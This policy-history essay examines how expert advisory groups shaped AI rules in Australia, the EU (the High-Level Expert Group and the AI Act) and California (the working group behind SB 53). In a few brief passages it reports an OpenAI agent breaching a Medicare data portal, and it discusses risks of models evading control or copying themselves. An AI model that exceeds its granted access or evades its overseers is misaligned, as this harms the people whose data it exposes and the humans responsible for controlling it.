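On the public record, company leaders have more visibly affected a specific decision than the philanthropic network has. Officials blamed a call from Sacks for the cancelled ceremony, and the review period was a third as long when the order came back. Reporting on the network established who paid whom and where the recipients worked, but not which provision would have been different without them. The network's influence may be harder to detect because it works more slowly, by shaping which questions staff consider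 serious. It has also proved easy to reverse, as when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Some of the executives whose companies that order had regulated later joined the president's council.

Publishing who funds fellows and advisers would help with both problems, because a legislator could then discount a briefing or ask for a second one. Disclosure would have done little about the calls in May 2026, because everybody already knew what the callers owned.

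### Australia's abandoned guardrails

Australia's government appointed a balanced group, adopted much of the approach the group had been asked to advise on, and then changed its mind. In February 2024 Ed Husic, the industry minister, named twelve members to a temporary AI Expert Group to advise on mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. Most were academics and specialists in law, ethics and computer science, including the AI researcher Toby Walsh and the former human rights commissioner Ed Santow. Their term ended on 30 June.

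In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails, which gave the experts reason to think they had succeeded. Organisations would have to test their systems, keep records, allow for human oversight and give people a way to challenge decisions. The rules would cover high-risk uses, such as some decisions about employment, and the most general models, so they addressed both present harms and future risks.

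Husic lost his cabinet post after the May 2025 election, before the proposed guardrails had become law. That August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing them until officials had checked whether existing laws were enough. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government dropped separate mandatory guardrails, relied mainly on existing laws and promised an AI Safety Institute to monitor the risks. Ministers were still taking expert advice, but from economists who put more weight on the costs of regulation, and the temporary group no longer existed to reply.

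In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach revived interest in tougher rules, which two years of expert advice and consultation had failed to secure. It did not by itself bring back the ten guardrails, and rules written in response to a rogue agent would not necessarily include the guardrails meant to protect people from unfair decisions about jobs.

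## How the EU's expert group wrote its guidelines, and what the AI Act kept

The European Union also took its early advice on AI from a temporary group, but in its case a binding law followed. In June 2018 the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked it for ethics guidelines for people who develop and use AI, and for recommendations to governments on policy and investment.

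Several members later openly described how they wrote the guidelines, so outsiders know more than usual about what the group left out. Under pressure from industry members, the group removed the term "red lines", meaning uses of AI to be forbidden outright. It also cut a passage on long-term risks to little more than a footnote. Five years later, the EU's AI Act included outright bans and rules for the most advanced models.

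### Fifty-two members and nine months

The group had 52 members from 28 countries. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, lists 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and three more from industry associations, which gave industry half the seats. Ten members represented organisations that work on consumer protection and civil rights, and only four were experts in ethics. AlgorithmWatch and a group of Swiss researchers responded to the draft guidelines in *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*. This response, written mainly by Loi, lists 24 business representatives, 17 academics, five people from civil society and six others. Industry was the largest bloc in both counts, which probably differ because they classify associations and public bodies differently.

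Some companies also had more than one link to the group. The software company SAP had its own AI expert in the group and belonged to Digitaleurope, a lobby association with a seat. The group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that industry dominated the group too much, and found it remarkable that it had no academic expert on data protection.

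Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, explains why the Commission invited so many companies: the guidelines were voluntary, so the people who would have to apply them needed to help write them. Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission but was not a member. Her argument is reasonable for a practical handbook but weaker for the group's other task, because companies that know how to test an AI system also have an interest in whether the law requires them to test it.

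The members had six months to produce a first draft and three more to revise it. The Commission also gave nine months to an expert group on digital technology and labour markets, but that group had only nine members, and the AI group had a second report to write as well. The AI group met in person nine times and, according to Loi, split into 14 working groups that met in parallel. This schedule probably favoured members whose employers could spare staff to read drafts.

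The group's rules called for decisions by consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed, and any member could publish a dissenting opinion. Smuha rightly argues that no set of stakeholders could impose its views on the others, but consensus also lets a determined bloc keep proposals out, as Groux and colleagues warned about committees in general. A vote would not have helped the critics of industry much either, because if all 52 members had voted, the 26 from industry could have denied anyone else a majority.

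### How the red lines disappeared

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger represented Europe's universities in the group. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were originally assigned to define red lines. They held several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens as practised in China, automatic identification of people by face recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. Bergmann's part in this work suggests that not everyone from industry opposed the idea.

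According to members whom Klöver and Fanta interviewed, industry representatives pressed the group to remove the term "red lines" from the entire document. The final version contains neither that term nor "non-negotiable". Pachl attributed the removal above all to Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, whose members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so this account of who was responsible comes from one side, though nobody disputes that the terms were removed.

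Part of the change had already happened by 18 December 2018, when the Commission published a draft for public comment. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) discusses dangerous uses under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI". The section begins with a warning that the members had not agreed on how concerning the listed items were. The items are close to those Metzinger described.

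The wording is inconsistent, probably because 52 people wrote it in a hurry. In a passage on citizens' rights, the members wrote that "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." Five pages later they objected to large-scale scoring "especially" when it was disproportionate or had no clear and legitimate purpose, which implies that some scoring might be acceptable. They supported the European Parliament's call for a binding position on autonomous weapons, but added that such weapons could reduce collateral damage.

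In the final text of 8 April 2019, the group moved the critical concerns to a list of examples at the end, next to examples of AI's benefits. It also added a section on trade-offs, because people who commented on the draft had asked what to do when two principles conflict. Metzinger complained, "There are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document".

That is wrong if taken literally. As Smuha points out, the members wrote in the final text that certain rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and may not be weighed against other goals. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the developer should not go ahead with the system in that form. But this leaves the developer to judge whether a particular product violates human dignity. A company selling face recognition to the police could conclude in good faith that its product was fine. A red line would have been more useful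 to critics and less welcome to companies because it would have named the product.

### How the long-term risks became a footnote

The dispute over long-term risks did not divide industry from its critics in the same way. The members had included a subsection headed "Potential longer-term concerns" in the December draft. They accepted that all existing AI was specialised and that the concerns were speculative, but pointed to the scale of the possible harm and recommended spending money to reduce the uncertainty. They gave as examples three kinds of system that did not yet exist.

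- Artificial consciousness would mean AI systems with subjective experience. The members warned that developers might create large amounts of suffering, and that some of these systems might need rights of their own.
- Artificial moral agents would reach moral judgements by themselves and act on them, which could make it harder to hold people responsible for the results.
- A self-improving general AI would build more powerful successors without supervision. It might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built them in carefully, because nothing would guarantee that its goals survived repeated redesign.

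Only the last of these is the usual argument about loss of control. Listing it alongside machine consciousness made the passage easier to reject, because a reader who found one example fanciful might dismiss all three.

The members called this subsection "highly controversial" in the draft and asked the public for help. Smuha calls general AI and moral agents the "most blatant example" of conflicting views among the more than 500 comments they received. AlgorithmWatch's response firmly opposed the passage. Loi wrote that the members had given no scientific basis for it, and that "merely hypothetical ideas of long-term harm" could weaken the document's respectability and practical relevance.

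Klöver and Fanta report that two members of the group, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. The article quotes neither of them, and Smuha does not mention a threat. She does confirm that the members fought hard over the subject and were still debating it in the last hour of their last meeting in March 2019. She says most members accepted that someone should assess long-term risks, but disagreed about whether general AI and moral agents were real examples.

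In the end, the members recorded in a footnote that some of them saw strong AI, artificial consciousness and superintelligence as possible long-term risks and that many others considered this unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta wrote that the section had "disappeared completely", which slightly overstates the cut. The main text kept a short paragraph that recommended regularly reassessing long-term concerns, but it no longer listed any specific risks.

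The evidence does not suggest that industry caused this deletion. Smuha says that on the most controversial points, including general AI, members often did not divide by stakeholder group, and the two people who reportedly threatened to leave were academics who worked on ethics. They may have thought the passage was bad science. Metzinger, also an ethicist, wanted to keep both the long-term passage and the bans on existing uses of AI, and he lost on both. In this group, at least, removing the future risks did not lead to stronger guidelines on present harms.

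### What else changed in the final text

Other revisions made the guidelines clearer, and in places stricter. The group cut the draft's five ethical principles to four and its ten requirements for trustworthy AI to seven. It dropped the principle of beneficence, or "do good", which had been another of its most disputed points. It merged eight of the requirements into four pairs, such as robustness with safety and privacy with data governance. It kept transparency and accountability separate, and added a requirement on the wellbeing of society and the environment.

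The expert group also changed the definition of trustworthy AI. The draft definition had two components. One combined respect for the law with respect for ethical principles, and the other was technical robustness. Some commenters feared that companies would treat ethical principles as a substitute for legal duties. A small "legal task force" within the group went through the text to remove that ambiguity, and the final definition requires AI to be lawful, ethical and robust.

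The members ended the guidelines with a list of questions that organisations could use to assess their own systems. They doubted whether the list would work because they had run out of time to test it, so they persuaded the Commission to run a trial with companies and public bodies until December 2019. The final list appeared in July 2020.

### The charge of ethics washing

When the Commission presented the guidelines, Metzinger published an article accusing industry of ethics washing, by which he meant organising debates about ethics to delay or prevent binding law. The longer such a debate lasts, the longer a company can keep a business model that a law might forbid. He told Klöver and Fanta that governments sometimes do the same, and cited a Facebook-funded institute for AI ethics in Munich as an example of a company doing it.

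According to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the guidelines lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague. He also described "trustworthy AI" as "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can deserve trust and that an untrustworthy government with reliable AI will do more damage. Yet he thought the guidelines were "the best in the world on the subject" and wrote that the United States and China had nothing comparable.

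The mathematician Olle Häggström had helped Metzinger with some late passages that the group did not use. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment and quoted a further part of the article, in which Metzinger praised how the guidelines were anchored in European fundamental values. Metzinger objected that the group had destroyed the substance on long-term risks and concrete applications.

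Metzinger kept to this view. Times Higher Education reported that he told a later conference that industry had strongly dominated the guidelines, but that they were still the best available. He also wanted the EU to spend an eighth of its AI research budget on ethics. In *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), an interview with the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre, he again blamed business representatives above all for stifling more serious ethical approaches.

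Smuha replied that the critics were blaming the wrong people. The Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, and no expert group can make binding rules. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and the Commission had never promised to hold off on new ones. Every member, including Metzinger, had signed the guidelines, although each could have dissented in writing. In a *Nature Machine Intelligence* article that Smuha cites, Floridi also defended combining ethics and law.

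The unanimous signatures are weaker evidence than they look. A member can sign a compromise to keep influence over the next document, and the guidelines carry a notice on their first page that not every member agrees with every statement. Smuha is right, though, that the Commission chose to make the guidelines voluntary.

The charge of delay has some support. In November 2018 the group stopped working on its recommendations about legislation because it feared the guidelines would not be ready in time. Klöver and Fanta thought the pause benefited Digitaleurope, since the association saw little need for stricter laws. But the pause lasted only months, and the group published its recommendations on 26 June 2019. If anyone hoped the guidelines would replace legislation altogether, they were disappointed, because the EU later adopted one of the most detailed AI laws in the world.

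### From recommendations to a disappointing White Paper

The Commission supported the seven requirements in an official policy statement on the day the guidelines came out. Smuha notes that this is rare for the roughly 700 expert groups that advise the Commission. The ideas also spread to the OECD, which published its own AI principles a month later using the same concept of trustworthy AI. Forty-two countries adopted those principles. Some of the experts also served on the OECD's group, and the Commission was a member of it, which partly explains the resemblance.

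Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had been on opposite sides over red lines, were jointly responsible for drafting the 33 policy and investment recommendations. Pachl expected it to be difficult, but the finished document, published eleven weeks after the guidelines, went further than they had. The members asked the EU to consider compulsory record-keeping, audits and checks before use for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives, and to explore binding rules on the critical concerns. They also recommended a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals, although the guidelines had contained no red lines.

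The different audiences may explain this. The guidelines were voluntary standards for companies, and a company might reasonably dislike standards that condemned its products. The recommendations were for legislators, who would hold their own debate before banning anything. A ban on state scoring of citizens would also have cost most European companies very little.

As the Commission's incoming president, Ursula von der Leyen had promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. On 19 February 2020, the Commission instead published a White Paper, a discussion document that sets out options for a law. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another of the group's ethicists, described their reaction in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background.

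They liked some of it, especially a plan to check high-risk systems before companies could sell them in Europe. But they thought the division into high-risk and low-risk sectors was far too crude, because harmful uses can occur in any sector and spread from one to another. The Commission had left out autonomous weapons and ignored the group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university.

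The Commission's treatment of the group seems to have hurt most. It wrote the White Paper without the members' direct input and published it before they had finished their work. Nobody sent them a copy, so they read about it in the press. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh concluded that the few ethicists among the 52 members had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

The European Commission, by contrast, describes the group's work as central to its approach to AI and lists the White Paper among the initiatives that used it. Both accounts have some merit. The White Paper kept the idea of trustworthy AI and proposed rules on data, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness, all of which the group had discussed. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh were looking for measures that would have cost money or banned something, and most of these were missing from the White Paper.

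### What the AI Act kept

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The group's seven requirements had the clearest influence on it. In its memorandum on the proposal, the Commission said it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the group's guidelines. High-risk systems include those that employers use to choose job applicants or that banks use to judge borrowers. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act require the companies that supply these systems to manage risks, control data quality, keep records, allow for human oversight and make the systems accurate and secure.

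The legislators gave the seven requirements unequal legal force. They left the wellbeing of society and the environment mainly to voluntary codes of conduct. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, mention all seven, but as non-binding principles.

The five critical concerns of December 2018 fared very differently from one another.

| Concern in the 2018 draft | Guidelines of April 2019 | AI Act of 2024 |
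|---|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Listed as a concern | Ban on harmful social scoring (Article 5) |
| Identification without consent | Listed as a concern | Ban on live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions (Article 5) |
| Covert AI systems | Listed as a concern | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) |
| Autonomous weapons | Listed as a concern | Outside the Act, which exempts military uses (Article 2) |
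| Self-improving AI and other long-term concerns | Short paragraph, with examples in a footnote | Duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk (Articles 51 to 55) |

Article 5 sets red lines without calling them that. Table.Media, a German trade publication, used the term for the ban on social scoring. But the article makes important exceptions for the police, who may, with authorisation, use live face recognition to look for missing people or suspects in serious crimes, among other purposes. Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted some uses of AI to be non-negotiable, but Parliament and national governments settled the limits on live face recognition through long negotiations.

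The rules for advanced models address a wider range of dangers than the deleted passage did. The Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. In one recital, the legislators give examples such as help with chemical or biological weapons, problems controlling a model, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The last example comes close to the self-improving AI that many members of the expert group had considered unrealistic. The same recital mentions harmful bias and discrimination, so the category covers present harms as well as future risks. The legislators left out artificial consciousness and moral agents.

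### What brought the deleted subjects back

The order of events helps to separate the possible causes, which are different for the bans and for the rules on advanced models.

The Commission proposed the original bans 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot explain them. The expert group's work is a more plausible explanation. The group discussed citizen scoring and face recognition in 2018 and recommended a ban on mass scoring in June 2019. But the White Paper, published almost eight months later, contained no bans, so the recommendation was not enough by itself. In January 2021, about sixty civil society organisations publicly asked the Commission to put red lines in its coming proposal, and members of the European Parliament made similar demands. The proposal, published three months later, included prohibitions.

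That sequence makes campaigners and Parliament the more likely immediate cause. The expert group may still have helped by supplying a list and making it respectable to discuss bans, though China's scoring schemes had alarmed many Europeans before the group first met. Governments that had no plans for social scoring could also easily accept a ban on it.

Parliament's influence is easier to see in the bans it added. In June 2023 its members voted to prohibit emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the mass collection of face images from the internet to build databases. Both prohibitions are in the final Act. The 2018 draft had mentioned software that infers personality from facial expressions, but only as one of several methods of identification, and it did not propose a ban. Parliament also voted to ban all live face recognition in public places, but the final ban has exceptions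 because national governments wanted the police to be able to use it.

The group can claim hardly any credit for the Act's rules on advanced models. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and it sorted AI systems by intended purpose, which works poorly for such models. The proposal suited the AI described in the group's draft, in which every system was specialised. Officials could not have learned how to regulate a chatbot from the long-term passage. But the paragraph that survived did recommend regular reassessment, and an early reassessment might have shown that general-purpose models were coming.

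National governments began discussing general-purpose AI in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release. Campaigners, including the Future of Life Institute, had also argued that the AI Act should cover it. The governments agreed their negotiating position in early December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, which was too soon for it to be a response. Their plan was modest and had little to do with catastrophic risks. They wanted to extend some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI and settle the details later.

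The more ambitious rules came in 2023, when millions of people were using ChatGPT and some prominent AI researchers were warning of extinction. Parliament added duties for what it called foundation models in June, and the negotiators agreed on a separate level of systemic risk in December. ChatGPT therefore seems to be the main reason the rules became much stronger, but it had this effect partly because legislators were already halfway through writing the Act. If they had finished it in 2021, they would have had to reopen it to add these rules.

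Companies mostly lobbied for looser rules. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which were building foundation models, had argued against strict rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models and suggested codes of conduct instead. The three governments got only part of what they wanted, but negotiators limited the heaviest duties to the most capable models and relied on a code of practice to fill in the details.

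When the long-term risks returned, the legislators were responding to a product that anyone could try, whereas Metzinger had asked them to prepare for systems that did not exist. It is therefore hard to see the return of those risks as a late victory for the people who lost the argument in 2019. The Act does very little to settle whether a government should act before it can see the danger.

### When the rules for high-risk systems will apply

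The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were due to follow on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. Companies had also been pressing for a delay, and in July 2025 the heads of more than forty European firms had asked for a two-year pause. One of those firms, Airbus, had held a seat on the expert group.

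The EU changed the timetable in 2026. The obligations for listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. In December 2026, a company can therefore sell a hiring program in Europe without meeting the Act's requirements on data quality, record-keeping or human oversight, though general laws on discrimination and data protection still cover the program. The Act's requirements will take effect more than eight and a half years after the group published the guidelines from which the Commission derived them.

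Developers of the most capable models therefore already have duties under the Act, while most of its protections for an applicant rejected by a biased program have not yet taken effect. The rules for high-risk uses took longer to prepare and had more opponents because they cover far more companies and depend on standards for many different products. Nobody appears to have deliberately put future risks ahead of present harms. In the same set of amendments, legislators banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, which is a present harm and the kind of red line Metzinger wanted.

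## How a California working group turned a vetoed bill into law

Expert advice became law much faster in California than in the EU. On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and asked three scholars what the state should do instead. They delivered their final report in June 2025. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill in which legislators credited the group with recommending "sound principles".

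Few expert groups on AI have seen a law follow their advice as closely as SB 53 does. But many of the law's ideas were older than the group, and legislators dropped some of the measures the group had argued for most strongly.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to regulate AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have needed a safety protocol, protection against hackers and a way to shut the whole system down before they trained such a model. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a major cyberattack. Independent auditors would have checked their compliance, and a new state board would have kept the rules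 up to date.

Under the bill, a developer whose model caused deaths or serious damage could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The bill would also have let the state attorney general hold developers liable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Legislators passed it in August 2024 despite staunch resistance from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024).

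Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it too broad, because it would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions. Wiener would have had to cover more developers to meet the first objection, and regulate particular uses of AI, as the EU does for hiring and credit, to meet the second.

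Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of where AI capabilities are heading. He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous month. In 2024, California legislated on present harms and referred future risks to a group of experts.

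### The group and its question

Newsom named the group's leaders on the day of the veto (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). They were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, head of Berkeley's college of computing. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 that summer.

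He asked them for workable guardrails and a science-based analysis of frontier models and their risks, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The group took this to mean mainly the most capable models, so *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) left out AI's effects on jobs, the environmental harms of data centres and many kinds of misuse.

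All the listed contributors came from Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie or Harvard, whereas companies had held about half the seats on the EU's expert group. The contributors and reviewers also came from both sides of the wider dispute. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who studies how to hold companies accountable for harmful algorithms, helped write the report. The draft's reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who warns of catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such warnings.

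The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) had promised an open call for comments, and more than 60 people and organisations responded to the draft of 18 March 2025. Academics, companies and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of the responses. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) released the final version on 17 June. In it, the group added new evidence of risk, criticised computing thresholds more strongly and discussed protection for whistleblowers who are not employees.

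### Acting on risks without settled evidence

Bommasani and colleagues began with what the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on weak evidence may make rules that prove useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, it may act too late to prevent harm.

They also adopted that report's division of risks by strength of evidence. Scams, sexual images made without consent, biased outputs, unreliable answers and privacy violations have already caused clear harm. Evidence is growing but still unclear for large-scale job losses, AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks, and loss of control. This division roughly matches the one between present harms and future risks, although job losses are in the uncertain group.

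Bommasani and colleagues held that "evidence-based policy" should not be limited to established harms, and they counted historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence too. They argued that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. The comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, because that prediction rests on well-tested physics, while they described the science of AI evaluation as immature.

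The working group drew most of its argument from the history of other industries. The internet's designers had built its early networks for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student released a self-copying program that compromised 5–10% of connected machines within a day, but the insecure design remained in place as the network grew. The group concluded from this that governments should act while a technology is still taking shape.

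Tobacco companies told the public that the science was uncertain while their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63–83% accuracy, yet the company publicly called such projections speculative. The working group concluded from these cases that companies should have to disclose what they know about risks, and that outsiders should check it.

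These histories show how much harm delay can do when a danger is real. They provide little evidence of how often early warnings are right, because the warnings came true in all three. A more balanced selection would have included a feared technology that proved mostly harmless. Some commenters on the draft also pointed out that AI companies publish far more about safety than tobacco and oil companies did. The group agreed that the companies' motives might differ, but kept the comparisons.

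The group called the resulting policy "trust but verify". Developers know most about their own models, so the state should draw on their knowledge but make sure others can test their claims. The group cited an index of openness on which major developers averaged 31% for how they reduce risks and 15% for their models' effects after release. It also wanted a "safe harbor", or legal protection, for independent researchers, because many companies' terms of service let them ban people who look for flaws.

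Much of the report's newest evidence came from developers. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. These statements make the risk harder to dismiss, but they also show how much the public depended on what companies chose to reveal.

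A sceptic and a pessimist can both support this approach, since each expects the disclosures to prove them right. The approach works less well if a catastrophe comes suddenly, because publishing a risk assessment does not make a model safe. The group acknowledged the danger of "transparency washing", in which companies publish information and nothing else changes. It hoped that journalists, researchers and officials would use the information to demand more.

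### Five recommendations in four documents

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, more than two months before the group published its draft report. At first the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. He added the disclosure rules in July, about three weeks after the final report. On 16 July he accepted further amendments from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), and the July column of this table includes them.

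| Recommendation | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Report, June 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish safety protocols, with redactions | Publish information on data, safety, security, testing and effects after release | Publish a safety protocol, a report on each new model and assessments of internal use | Similar for large developers, but only the state sees summaries on internal use |
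| Third-party assessment | Independent audits | Independent testing, with a safe harbor for researchers | Annual audits from 2030 | No audits; developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who report violations | Consider covering contractors, and risks that break no law | All employees, and contractors who work on catastrophic risk | Only employees responsible for safety risks |
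| Incident reporting | To the attorney general within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users, narrow at first | To the attorney general within 15 days, and to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in danger | Same deadlines, but to the emergency services office and for fewer incidents |
| Thresholds | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Avoid relying on computing power alone or on general measures of company size; keep the test adjustable | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in annual revenue; the attorney general can adjust the test | 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue; only legislators can adjust the test |

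On incident reporting, Bommasani and colleagues built on an earlier recommendation by the National AI Advisory Committee, a federal group. Some of them had helped write that recommendation. The idea reached state law partly because the committee and the California working group shared members.

Wiener left out of SB 53 two of the kinds of transparency that the group wanted, about how developers acquire training data and about what happens after they release a model. A 2024 law already covered part of the information about training data. Developers had scored worst on transparency after release. Someone investigating unfair decisions about jobs or benefits would most need that information, because it would show where companies and agencies use a model. SB 53 therefore makes developers reveal much more about possible catastrophes than about everyday harms.

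### What disappeared after July

In July, the Assembly committee added an audit requirement to SB 53 based on the group's report, comparing a company that assesses itself to a student who grades his own exam. It set the starting date at 2030 because few qualified auditors existed. The requirement stayed in the bill for less than two months and was removed by 5 September, one of many changes that the committee's September analysis said were made to address opponents' concerns. The law now requires large developers to state how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but it does not require them to hire any.

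The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. In July, the $10 million maximum applied only to a developer that knowingly broke the law for a second time in a way that endangered lives or risked a catastrophe. A first violation of that kind already carried a maximum of $1 million. For minor, unintended violations, the maximum rose from $10,000 to $1 million, although the amount must reflect how serious the violation is. Business groups complained that a company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error.

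The higher revenue threshold also had mixed effects. A company with $300 million in revenue and a frontier model would have had every duty under the July bill. Under the final law, it has to report incidents and publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, but it does not need a safety framework. A company with $50 million in revenue would have had no duties under the July bill, but now has the basic ones.

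Other changes received less attention but could matter more. The July version of the bill required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned in training. The final law requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. A hostile government could steal a model able to help design weapons, and the state might not find out until someone was hurt. Legislators also removed a requirement to tell the state when a model first crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds.

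Some changes weakened the bill, but another requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish and lets the attorney general seek a penalty if they do not. This gives some legal force to promises that companies used to make voluntarily.

### What counts as a catastrophe

In SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The July amendments had lowered the number of victims from 100. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), adds that the model must do at least one of these things:

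- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful activities of the federal government, falls in share prices, and information that people could easily find elsewhere. The last exclusion reflects the group's advice to look at "marginal risk", the danger that a model adds beyond what a search engine already makes possible.

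Most present harms are outside the definition. If a hiring program built on a frontier model rejects 10,000 applicants because their names sound foreign, the harm does not count, because nobody dies, no property is lost, and the program does none of the listed things. Cloning a grandson's voice to swindle someone does not count either, because a human is directing the fraud. The duty to report incidents is somewhat broader, since a developer must report a loss of control that injures even one person, but it does not cover discrimination or invasions of privacy.

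California dealt with many of these harms separately. In 2024 Newsom signed bills on sexually explicit deepfakes, deceptive election content, performers' digital likenesses and watermarks for AI-generated material (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). In October 2025 he signed a law on companion chatbots but vetoed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. State civil rights rules on automated hiring took effect that month.

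Legislators passed bills on both present harms and future risks, so this record does not suggest that future risks crowded out present harms. It suggests that a harm's chances of being regulated depended on who would bear the cost of preventing it. Rules on software used to manage staff would affect far more businesses than rules against sexual deepfakes, which few businesses need to make.

Some organisations that work mainly on present harms supported SB 53 anyway. Its backers included California's labour federation and the campaign group Oakland Privacy, alongside the Future of Life Institute and other groups that worry about loss of control. They could all support making companies disclose more without settling which danger was worse.

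### Whether the group changed the outcome

Officials gave the group a great deal of credit. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) said the law built on the group's recommendations, and Wiener's office said the bill enacted them. The Assembly committee quoted the report at length to justify the July amendments. The timing supports this account, since Wiener added the disclosure rules only after the final report appeared.

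However, most of the main ideas in SB 53 were already in SB 1047, including published safety protocols, whistleblower protection, CalCompute and the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Newsom had accepted in his veto message that California needed safety protocols. Several leading companies were also publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would formalise what Anthropic and many of its competitors already did. Because SB 53 mostly required existing practice, it was unlikely to meet as much resistance as SB 1047.

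New York is a rough comparison. Its legislature passed a similar bill in June 2025 without a governor-appointed group like California's, days before that group released its final report. Some kind of transparency law was therefore possible without such a group, though New York's governor had yet to sign the bill.

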